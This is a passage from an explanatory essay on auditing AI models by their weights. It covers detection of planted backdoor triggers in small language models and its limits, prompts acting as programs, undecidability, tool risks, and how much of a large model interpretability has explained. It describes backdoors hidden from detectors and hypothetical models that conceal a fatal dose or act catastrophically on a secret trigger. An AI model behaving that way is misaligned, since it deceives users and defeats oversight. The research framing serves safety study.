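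The method subtracts the weights of a trusted model from those of the suspect and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the early layers. On its own, this measurement is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) tends to affect the same tokens. The method therefore compares each token with what is normal for it:

score = (strength in the suspect − average among clean models) ÷ standard deviation among clean models

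A token with a strength of 9 scores 8 if clean models average 5 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A token with a strength of 20 scores only 0.5 if clean models average 19 with a standard deviation of 2.

In all 14 ordinary backdoored models, the highest-scoring word-like token belonged to the trigger. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger". Eight models were versions of SmolLM2-360M and six were versions of GPT-2-medium. Khilar fixed the procedure before running these tests. The training data also included decoy phrases that resembled the trigger but were paired with honest answers, so the method could not succeed just by detecting an unusual phrase.

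The auditor in this experiment knew nothing about the trigger, not even whether there was one. But she had the original model that the suspect model was made from, and about six clean fine-tuned versions of that original. The method also requires the trigger to contain a word-like token of at least three letters. It always outputs some token, even for a clean model, so a separate test is needed to decide whether a backdoor exists. That test flagged none of six clean models.

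The samples are small. The 14 models share only six trigger designs, and zero false alarms among six models is compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 39%. The method also did not locate the mechanism. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. The early layers contained a trace of the backdoor, but the network could produce the behavior without it.

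Even so, this is evidence against the claim that the only way to learn how a network will behave is to run it. Khilar ran the trusted original model to find out how it represents each token, but did not run the suspect model. An auditor who wanted the whole phrase would still have to guess the rest and confirm the guess by running the suspect model.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) looked for the hidden behavior instead of its trigger in fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters. They extracted the main directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights and translated each into a ranked list of words. With their best method, a word naming the behavior ranked in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. For a model that secretly steers its answers towards whales, that word would be "whale".

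Half of these settings used models trained to behave like the original on ordinary prompts. Comparing outputs on ordinary text worked badly in these settings and well in the others, while the best weight-based method worked about as well in both. These settings matter most to the dispute because the weights contained evidence that ordinary test results lacked.

But the figure of 11 in 12 is not a detection rate, because the researchers knew which word to look for, while an auditor would have to recognize it among many others. They call their score a yardstick for comparing methods and do not report a false-positive rate. They also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A variant of their method that looks for triggers ranked the trigger phrase just as high in a control model, where the phrase had no effect. The variant had found a phrase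 that the model learned to recognize during fine-tuning, and such a phrase need not trigger a backdoor.

Detectors that work on small models may not work on large ones. Khilar cites earlier detectors that examined only weights and perfectly separated backdoored from clean models at 1.5 billion parameters. At 7 billion, a backdoored model scored higher than a clean one only 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One detector of this type also needed 400 clean and 100 backdoored examples for each original model. Both 2026 papers report that someone who knows how a detector works can hide a backdoor from it.

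### Finding a known kind and ruling out all kinds

An auditor can confirm a positive result by entering the suspected phrase and watching the model misbehave, but a negative result is much harder to interpret. Suppose one fine-tuned model in 1,000 has a certain kind of backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. A model that passes then has about one chance in 10,000 of containing that kind of backdoor. Researchers would need to test about 300 clean models without a false alarm to show that the false-positive rate is below 1%, and Khilar had six.

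That calculation also applies only to the kind of backdoor for which the detection rate was measured. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes a harmless trigger, nine tokens of Latin, that makes the model Gaperon-8B switch from English to French. The paper reports that tests of the model's internal representations still indicated English through most of the later layers, so a defense that checked those layers for French would have missed the trigger. The developers planted the trigger during the model's original training, so an auditor would also have no clean earlier version to subtract from the model.

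Khilar cites proofs that an attacker who constructs a network's weights directly can plant backdoors that no efficient auditor could detect. For one class of networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power could not tell a backdoored network from a clean one. She could run every input and find the ones that cause bad behavior, but clean networks of that class must have similar inputs, or she could use them to tell the two apart.

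Backdoors that come from training on examples may be easier to find. Khilar also cites Kaneko's argument that training can install a trigger only if an algorithm can learn it from examples, and that someone with the weights can then reconstruct the trigger. The experiments on small models fit this argument but do not prove it.

The evidence therefore suggests that some planted backdoors of known kinds can be found in small models when a clean original is available, but it does not support certifying that a model has no hidden behavior. Parulekar and Liu likewise describe their probability estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees. All the detection experiments used planted behaviors, so they do not show how well these methods would find a dormant behavior that arose unintentionally in training.

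## Behavior that depends on context and repeated steps

The experiments with planted triggers tested for behavior that training had put into the weights, but a user can also specify behavior in the prompt. Suppose a prompt tells a medical model to start with a dose of 10 milligrams, double it five times and advise the patient to take the result. The result is 320 milligrams, which is fatal for some drugs. The model only has to multiply and follow instructions to give this advice. With one doubling, the same mechanisms would give 20 milligrams, which may be harmless.

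This points to an objection that would stand even if researchers understood the weights perfectly. An engineer can understand every line of an interpreter, a program that reads and runs other programs, without knowing what a program written next year will do. In Olah's comparison with software, the parameters are the program, but in this objection the trained network is the machine and the prompt is the program. Meijer, in *Virtual Machinations*, calls language models "dynamic, end-user programmable neural computers".

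Understanding an interpreter supports some claims about every program it can run. If a language has no instruction for deleting files, no program written in it can delete one. But a language model can output almost any text, so few useful limits of this kind follow from its design.

### How a prompt changes what fixed weights do

Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt. The same model may triple the next number after "2 → 6, 5 → 15" and square it after "2 → 4, 5 → 25". In *Mechanistic Interpretability of In-Context Learning*, von Oswald (2023) hypothesizes that the network runs a learning algorithm on the examples during its forward pass. If so, researchers could find that algorithm in the weights, but what it learns would still depend on the prompt.

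*Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) describes one way that context can change the function an MLP layer applies to the rest of the input while the layer's stored weights stay the same. An attention layer passes information from the context to the MLP layer, with the same effect as if the context had modified that layer's weights. Suppose a neuron has a weight of 2 and receives a signal of 3, so the signal contributes 6. If the context raises the signal to 6, the contribution is 12, the same as if the signal had stayed at 3 and the weight had risen to 4.

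Hu, Liu and colleagues prove in *In-Context Algorithm Emulation in Fixed-Weight Transformers* that a small transformer with frozen weights can emulate a broad class of algorithms, with the prompt selecting which one. Such proofs show what is possible with weights chosen for the purpose. The more a given model's behavior depends on its prompt, the better they describe it. An image classifier that only labels photographs takes no instructions, so the objection hardly affects it.

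### One pass and many

A single forward pass is a bounded computation. A model with 96 layers applies all 96 to each token, no matter how hard the question is. But over a longer reply, each pass can build on what earlier passes wrote, so the text serves as a memory.

Suppose a prompt lists 1,000 coin tosses and asks whether the number of heads is even. A model that answers immediately has to combine all the tosses in one pass. If the model first writes a running tally ("odd, odd, even" and so on), each step only has to combine the latest entry with the next toss. Researchers call such intermediate text a chain of thought.

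Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's abilities grow with the number of intermediate steps, where n is the length of the input:

| Intermediate steps | What such transformers can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems within TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need working memory proportional to log n |
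| Proportional to n | All problems that a finite-state machine can solve, and possibly some others |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The coin tally is a finite-state machine with two states, "odd" and "even". The last two rows assume an idealized transformer. Each of its attention heads divides attention equally among only the highest-scoring positions, a token cannot attend to itself, and the normalization step is slightly more flexible than usual. In all four rows, the number of bits in each activation can grow with the logarithm of the total length. That logarithm is about 20 for 1,000 input tokens and a million steps, and about 40 for a trillion steps.

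### A network that can run any program

A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a finite table of rules. With enough time, it can carry out any computation that an ordinary computer can. A system is Turing-complete if it can imitate every Turing machine.

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, constructed a single transformer that can compute any computable function when it receives the right prompt. The prompt contains a program in a small language with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions move along a tape, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halt. This program flips one bit:

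0. If the cell holds 1, go to instruction 3.
1. Write 1.
2. Halt.
3. Write 0.
4. Halt.

The transformer writes down each step it carries out, and later passes use this record to work out the state of the tapes. If a Turing machine needs t steps, the transformer needs on the order of t log t steps. The transformer cannot have memorized the answers, because it is finite and there are infinitely many computable functions. The prompt cannot list all of a function's answers either, because it is also finite and a function can have infinitely many inputs.

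The proof requires exact arithmetic, unlimited text and precision that grows with the logarithm of the length. It also uses hardmax attention, in which only the highest-scoring positions count. Real models use softmax, which gives every position some weight. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to softmax by imitating a machine that stores whole numbers in counters, because softmax attention is better suited to counting than to finding one exact position. To handle arbitrary inputs, the network also needs information about the distance between tokens. Without it, the programs in the paper's construction cannot even recognize palindromes.

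Later proofs need less precision. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of the running time, but the network's depth and width also grow, so one fixed network is not enough for every running time. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) credits Li and Wang with the first proof that needs only constant precision. Any proof of Turing-completeness must still assume a memory that grows as needed.

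*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini, 2024) reduces a universal Turing machine, which can run any other Turing machine, to 2,027 rules. Each rule specifies which symbol to add for a certain pair of symbols. If the sequence is A B C D, the machine reads A B, adds the symbol for that pair to the end, and moves on to B C. Google's commercial model Gemini 1.5 Pro applied all 2,027 rules correctly with one fixed system prompt and no change to its weights.

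Those 2,027 tests cover every possible input to a single step of the model under that prompt. They don't show whether the machine will ever halt on a given input, because that question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case. If a checker could always tell whether a program halts, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program. Whether a program will ever give harmful advice is also undecidable, because a program can be written to give such advice if and only if some other computation finishes.

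In the experiment, Schuurmans and colleagues always took the most probable token, and they added new symbols to the end of a sequence that could be far longer than the model's context window, the stretch of text it can read at once. An ordinary chatbot doesn't work this way, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary use of Gemini is undecidable.

### Asking whether any input is accepted

Undecidability can arise even when a model reads its input only once. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given encoder return 1. An encoder here is a transformer that reads an input and returns a single number instead of writing text. For a spam filter, this could mean checking whether any message containing certain suspicious words gets through.

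No algorithm can decide, for every transformer encoder of a certain kind, whether it accepts at least one input. These encoders use hardmax attention, take inputs of any length, pass attention scores through a small ReLU network, and have position information that includes both a token's position and the sum of all positions up to it. The proof uses a puzzle in which tiles form a triangle, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. Rules determine which tiles may be neighbors and which must come first and last. The input lists the tiles row by row, and the encoder accepts it by returning 1 if the tiles obey the rules. For example, the fifth tile is the middle one in the third row, and the tile below it is the eighth. An attention head can find the eighth tile by adding the length of the third row to the fifth tile's position. No algorithm can decide for every set of rules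 whether some triangle obeys them, so none can decide for every such encoder whether it accepts some input, even though each pass over a given input is bounded.

The problem stays undecidable if precision grows with the logarithm of the input's length, but it becomes decidable under either of two restrictions. One is a limit on the input's length, which leaves finitely many inputs to try. If running time is measured against the limit itself, the problem is NP-complete, like the verification of fixed networks. If it is measured against the number of digits in the limit, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, a class of problems whose solutions may take exponential time to check. A limit of a million tokens has only seven digits, and adding an eighth makes the permitted inputs ten times as long. NEXPTIME-complete problems are proven to have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for NP-complete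 problems this is only conjectured.

The other restriction is arithmetic with a fixed number of bits, which real models use. If the position information also repeats after a fixed interval, any very long input contains stretches that can be removed without changing the encoder's answer. So if the encoder accepts at least one input, it accepts one whose length is at most exponential in the encoder's size. This holds for both softmax and hardmax, and it puts the problem in NEXPTIME. With arbitrary position information, the problem is still decidable but is at least as hard as any problem in NEXPTIME.

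Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether their undecidability and hardness results extend to softmax. The undecidability result rules out only fully automatic methods that always reach a correct answer, so a method that sometimes gives no answer is still possible. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) analyzes encoders whose heads each attend to exactly one position. The question is decidable for these encoders too, but the memory needed can grow exponentially with the network's size.

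### Fixed memory and exponential cost

Undecidability doesn't apply directly to a deployed model without outside storage, because its context window and numerical precision are both fixed. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) describes generation as movement between a finite number of states, which are the possible contents of the window. If the model always picks the most probable token, each state has only one successor, so the model must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat the same text forever. Running it until it stops or repeats a state would show whether the reply ever contains harmful advice.

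But the run could be too long to finish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) puts the number of states at about T^K for a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, which is also the number of possible K-token prompts. The paper also gives a smaller count that includes only valid language, but that is still far too many states to go through, and a program in a prompt need not be valid language.

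A prompt could tell a model to count to a 40-digit number and then give harmful advice. At a billion steps a second, the count would take more than 10^22 years. No one could wait long enough to see the advice or be harmed by it, so it is reasonable for a safety claim to cover only a limited number of steps.

### Bounding the steps

The Alignment Research Center applies the matching sampling principle to a universal Turing machine. The parameters θ become a program, which must halt after one million steps. The conjecture is then that a single estimator, given an explanation of any such program, can estimate the program's average output as well as sampling can. Sampling needs 10,000 runs for an ε of 0.01, which would take up to 10 billion steps. An estimator that worked for every such program would also work for neural networks, because a Turing machine can imitate a network using a program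 only slightly longer than the network's parameters.

The limit guarantees that every run produces an answer. Anyone who has the dose prompt can run it and see that the answer is 320 milligrams. But the limit doesn't help testers find a harmful prompt that nobody has written yet. ARC gives the example of a model that acts catastrophically when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model would need few steps to check the factors by multiplying them, but testers have no feasible way to find them.

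The explanation covers the program in θ but can't anticipate a procedure in the prompt, which is part of the context. ARC also considers a version in which θ is empty and the context is a random program. The estimator then gets no explanation and would probably have to search for structure on its own. ARC calls this version "arguably bold", and it still requires accuracy only on average. Most random programs have no interesting structure, but a person who writes a harmful procedure chooses it deliberately, so an estimator that is accurate on average could still be wrong about that procedure.

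A stricter limit could rule out some harm on every prompt. If the model could carry out at most three doublings, it could not get from 10 milligrams to more than 80 by this procedure, but it would also fail at many useful calculations.

Developers can apply tighter bounds to one prompt at a time. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) checks statements about a model's possible replies, such as whether a dose above 100 milligrams has less than a 1% chance of appearing within 20 tokens. To keep the calculation manageable, it follows only a limited set of likely tokens at each step. Even three tokens per step produce 59,049 possible ten-token replies and about 3.5 billion 20-token replies. The method is therefore best suited to short replies, and it could miss harm that begins with an unlikely token.

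### Mechanisms that act in every context

Another reply to the interpreter objection is that researchers don't need to foresee every prompt if harmful behavior always relies on a general mechanism, such as one for planning or deception. An interpreter may use a single routine to open files for every program, so an engineer can add a check there that also covers programs nobody has written yet. If a language model used one mechanism whenever it deceived people, researchers could monitor or remove that mechanism without predicting the model's prompts.

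The dose prompt shows what this would and would not cover. If the model recognizes that 320 milligrams is fatal and conceals this from the patient, the deception mechanism is active and a monitor could detect it. If the model just doubles the number five times, there is no deception to detect, but the patient is in the same danger.

A mechanism that compares every dose with a safe limit would help in both cases. Researchers would then need to show that no prompt can disable or bypass the check, for instance by asking for the dose as "64 times 5". They would still have to account for every possible prompt, but for only one safeguard instead of everything the model might do, which could be easier.

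A prompt can also supply a mechanism that the weights lack. If the prompt includes instructions to list every option, score each one and keep the best, the model can plan by following them, even if researchers have correctly concluded that the weights contain no planner. The plan may then be easier to find by reading the chain of thought than by studying the weights, but only if the model writes its steps in a form people can understand.

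### Memory and tools

Many models can now save notes, search the web and run other programs, so the whole system's behavior depends on more than the weights and the prompt. Schuurmans and colleagues describe an earlier result that a language model with external memory could simulate a universal Turing machine. They consider that result weaker than their own because ordinary software outside the model did part of the computation. But that software matters as much as the model for a safety claim, because people use the two together.

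A one-megabyte notes file has 2^8,000,000, or about 10^2,400,000, possible contents, far more than the number of possible 1,000-token prompts. If the operator can keep adding storage, the argument from fixed memory no longer gives a fixed limit. Notes also weaken a limit on steps per session. A model limited to a million steps per session can save an intermediate result and continue in the next session, so it can take a billion steps over a thousand sessions.

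Even a perfect explanation of a model's weights would not reveal faults in the web pages and programs it uses. Suppose the medical model looks up the number of doublings on a web page. If someone changes that number from one to five after the inspection, the advice changes from 20 milligrams to 320, although the weights and the user's prompt are the same. Or the model may send a correct request to a dosing program that confuses milligrams with grams, then pass on an answer that is wrong by a factor of 1,000.

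Developers can check tools separately, as they would other software, and can restrict what each tool can do. If an infusion pump cannot deliver more than 50 milligrams a day, that limit holds whatever the prompt, saved notes or weights. But it applies only to drugs given through the pump, so the model can still tell a patient to swallow 320 milligrams at home.

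## How much of a large language model has been explained

The problems with prompts and tools would remain even if researchers completely understood a model's weights. Researchers are far from understanding the weights of the language models people use, and how far depends on the measure. They might measure how much of the network's activations an explanation reproduces, or how much of its performance remains when the explanation replaces the original. They might also count the prompts on which they learned something, or the parameters whose role they know.

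### Why the percentages differ

These figures can differ enormously, even for one explanation of one small model. Performance is usually measured by loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divided a model's weights into about 10,000 simple parts and then ran it with only the parts that seemed to matter for each token. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and the reduced version had a loss of 2.94. A model that guessed evenly among all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.83, so the reduced version kept 97% of the original's improvement over guessing:

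(10.83 − 2.94) ÷ (10.83 − 2.71) = 0.97

But most of the drop in a model's loss happens early in training. The original reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training, so measured by training, the same parts recover only 12% of the model. Running all the parts at once gave a loss of 2.72, which the original reached after 82% of its training, and the last hundredth of a point took the remaining 18%.

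Even the 97% figure gives no information about what is missing. A phrase that appears once in a billion tokens has almost no effect on average loss or on the share of activations reproduced, so an explanation could leave out the mechanism that responds to it and score about as well. Researchers also train feature dictionaries on sampled activations, so a feature that never appears in the sample may have no entry.

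### Tracing one prompt at a time

The best-known attempt to explain a widely used model is Anthropic's study of its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using 30 million features instead of neurons. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram with arrows showing which features influenced which others and the output.

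Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas to Austin also contributed. To check this in the original model, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". When the model wrote a rhyming couplet, features for "rabbit" were active before it began the line that ended with that word.

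Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged for themselves what was satisfying, and they say that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Each graph also contains "error nodes", which stand for whatever the features failed to reproduce and have no interpretation. The graphs take the model's attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why the model attended to "Dallas". Both the errors and the attention patterns change with the prompt, so an explanation of one prompt may not carry over to another.

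Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the method, as a joint review on Neuronpedia describes. However, a graph can predict the right output while misrepresenting how the model computes it. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) reports that in a toy model with known workings, transcoders could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step links. In the Dallas example, the graph would show an arrow straight from Dallas to Austin, with no Texas in between. A developer who wanted to monitor the middle step would not know it existed. The Sacramento experiment is good evidence against this error for that prompt, but researchers need a similar test for every graph they rely on.

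### Networks with few connections

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron had few connections, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

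The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a quotation. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its performance, fixing each removed part at its average activation. The remaining circuits were about one sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, dense models with the same overall loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the text. But the main parts have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses only nine of them. Researchers can therefore understand a circuit completely without knowing everything its parts do.

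The circuit that determines how many brackets should close a list has seven nodes and four connections in its simplified form. It estimates how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. If a nested list has two opening brackets in its first 10 tokens, the average is 0.2. If no more brackets open, the average falls to 0.05 after 40 tokens, which is lower than the 0.1 of a flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long enough list would make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. Defenders of inspection hope for results like this, in which understanding a mechanism leads researchers to failures outside the original tests.

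Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues have not scaled them beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. They interpreted only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. They say their method cannot fully explain the most capable models. One alternative they suggest is to train a sparse model to match a dense one on a narrow subject, such as deception.

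Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, measured what share of individual weights have a simple description. They set one weight to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied. A good rule had to recover at least three quarters of the weight's effect there and leave at most a quarter for everywhere else. These are the shares of nonzero weights, sampled from MLP layers, whose rules also held up reliably on new text:

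| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

About 99% of the weights in the first model are zero, so counting them as explained would raise the explained share of its weights from 15% to over 99%. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim consider their figures a lower bound, because their rules can refer only to nearby tokens and can't express ideas such as "this phrase is about a person". But the new text came from the same kind of source as the old, so the rules might fail on unusual prompts.

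### Dividing the weights themselves

Individual weights in a dense model rarely have a clear role, but combinations of them might. Parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simpler matrices that add up to it. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each part as reading one direction in the incoming activations and writing another to the output. The parts are made from the original weights, unlike a transcoder, which is a new network.

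Suppose a matrix doubles two signals. One way to split it is into two parts that each double one signal. Another is into a part that adds the sum of the signals to both outputs and a part that adds their difference to the first output and subtracts it from the second. If the signals are 3 and 3, the sum part alone produces the outputs, 6 and 6, because the difference is 0. If the signals are 3 and 0, the outputs are 6 and 0, and the first split needs only one part while the second needs both. The methods select whichever split needs fewer parts on typical data, so the result depends on which inputs researchers use, even though the weights are finite and known.

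*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced this approach as attribution-based parameter decomposition. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a more practical successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, which uses simpler parts and learns which ones matter on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues then applied a third version to a complete small language model. Their method requires that the parts it marks as unimportant for a given token can be removed in any combination without affecting the output. Without this requirement, it could create a separate part for every training text and reproduce the model's answers without explaining how the model works.

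The decomposition covers about 28 million of the model's 67 million parameters. The rest convert tokens to vectors and back. The method could use up to 38,912 parts but used 9,972, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. When eight times as many parts were available, it used about the same number, whereas transcoders used nearly all their extra entries. The number of parts used may therefore depend more on the network than on the size of the dictionary. This is an improvement on the sparse autoencoders whose entries kept splitting, but it does not show that only one valid list of parts exists.

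The explanation also has gaps. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the combination of supposedly unimportant parts that would do the most damage if removed. On a scale where 0 means no change, the model's predictions changed by 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and by 40.2 after 320. Parts labeled unimportant evidently still affect the output in ways the explanation omits, although nobody removes parts from a model in ordinary use.

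*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) reports that parameter decomposition had recently reached models with 28 million parameters, not counting the token vectors. A model with 100 billion parameters is about 3,600 times larger. The paper proposes decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of data, which takes much less computation. This could help determine whether a model contains mechanisms related to a known subject, but it leaves out any mechanism that the chosen data don't activate.

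### What a complete inventory would cost

If the number of parts grows in proportion to a model's size, a 100-billion-parameter model would have about 36 million, close to the 30 million features in Anthropic's transcoder. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rule-writing method, which uses 100 candidate rules per part, allows a rough estimate of the cost of labeling them all. If each candidate rule costs a tenth of a cent, each part would cost 10 cents, and 30 million features would cost $3 million. Amodei thinks 30 million is a small fraction of the total, but even a billion features would cost only $100 million. Labeling all 100 billion individual weights would cost $10 billion and, at Pythia's success rate of 0.4%, would yield reliable rules for only 400 million of them.

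Checking the rules takes more work. Each rule requires two runs of the model over a test text, one for the places where the rule applies and one for the places where it doesn't. With a 10,000-token text and 100 rules per feature or weight, the model must process 2 million tokens for each one. Checking 30 million features would take 60 trillion tokens, or six times a training set of 10 trillion. Checking 100 billion weights would take 2 × 10^17 tokens, or 20,000 times that training set. A large company could therefore label tens of millions of parts if it already had a good list of them, but it could not label every weight.

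Labeling individual features doesn't explain how they combine. Describing every pair among 30 million features would cost about $45 trillion at 10 cents per pair, and many behaviors involve more than two features.

The arrows between parts in an attribution graph may not show how those parts combine. Suppose that features for "Texas" and "capital" each add 2 to the input of a neuron that promotes "Austin". If the neuron subtracts 3 before applying its ReLU, it activates only when both features do, but if it subtracts 1, either feature is enough. On a prompt that activates both features, the graph could show the same two arrows of strength 2 in both cases. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can calculate a model's output from such a graph without the model itself. They found early signs that parts interact more simply than in the worst case, but consider the evidence far from conclusive.

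### Whether to keep aiming for full understanding

Researchers disagree about whether to keep trying to explain large models. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argue that years of work have given little insight into AI behavior because the field rests on the false assumption that people can compress a huge model into terms they can follow. Their doubt is supported by the amount of information involved, since a model with 100 billion parameters might store 360 billion bits, enough to fill about 15,000 books of 1,000 pages each. A summary short enough for one person to read would leave out nearly all of this information, unless most of it follows from a few general rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the assumption in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that networks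 contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand.

One reply is that nobody has to hold the whole explanation in mind. A computer checks the seL4 proof, and ARC wants an algorithm to use its explanations, though ARC can't yet produce them even for the tiny trained networks in AlgZoo. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers the complaint that the field has achieved little by listing practical successes. In 2013, for example, researchers used a method for tracing an image network's decisions to design a better network, and the discovery of induction heads later led to better designs for language models. These examples show that partial understanding can be useful, but they are not evidence that full understanding is possible.

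Google DeepMind's interpretability team has come to a similar view about full understanding but still studies the insides of models. Its leader, Neel Nanda, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead", in Robert Wiblin's summary. The team's essay *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recommends choosing a measurable task related to safety and starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting a model or reading its chain of thought, then using complicated methods only if these fail. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's work on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being tested, where steering (adding a chosen direction to a model's activations) worked better than more complex techniques.

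Testing a method on measurable tasks lets researchers find out quickly if it doesn't work, though the tests cover only sampled inputs. One reader of the essay by Nanda's team objects that scientists can rarely say in advance how a breakthrough will be useful, and that Newton and Darwin could not have. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* (2026) argues that the approach favors whatever beats simple methods on a metric, even if no one understands the model better. Nanda's team allows curiosity-driven research but recommends limiting the time spent on it and then checking the results on a measurable task.

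Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on sparse models, defends the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He argues that knowing a model's mechanisms makes it much easier to find out what the model is really doing, and that the field keeps finding simpler circuits that match the model more faithfully. Knowing the mechanisms would matter most when two explanations fit a model's outputs. A medical model might refuse to recommend a lethal dose because it detects the danger, or only because it detects a test. Steering might change how often it refuses, but researchers need to know which mechanism produces the refusal to predict what the model would do outside the test.

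Gao explains why full understanding would be valuable. Few of his critics deny that it would be, but they doubt that it is possible. His own team accepts that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". So far, the circuits that researchers have explained in full perform simple tasks, closing quotation marks and counting brackets. Gao and colleagues propose building a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. If the circuits stayed small as the tasks became harder, the critics' case would be weaker.
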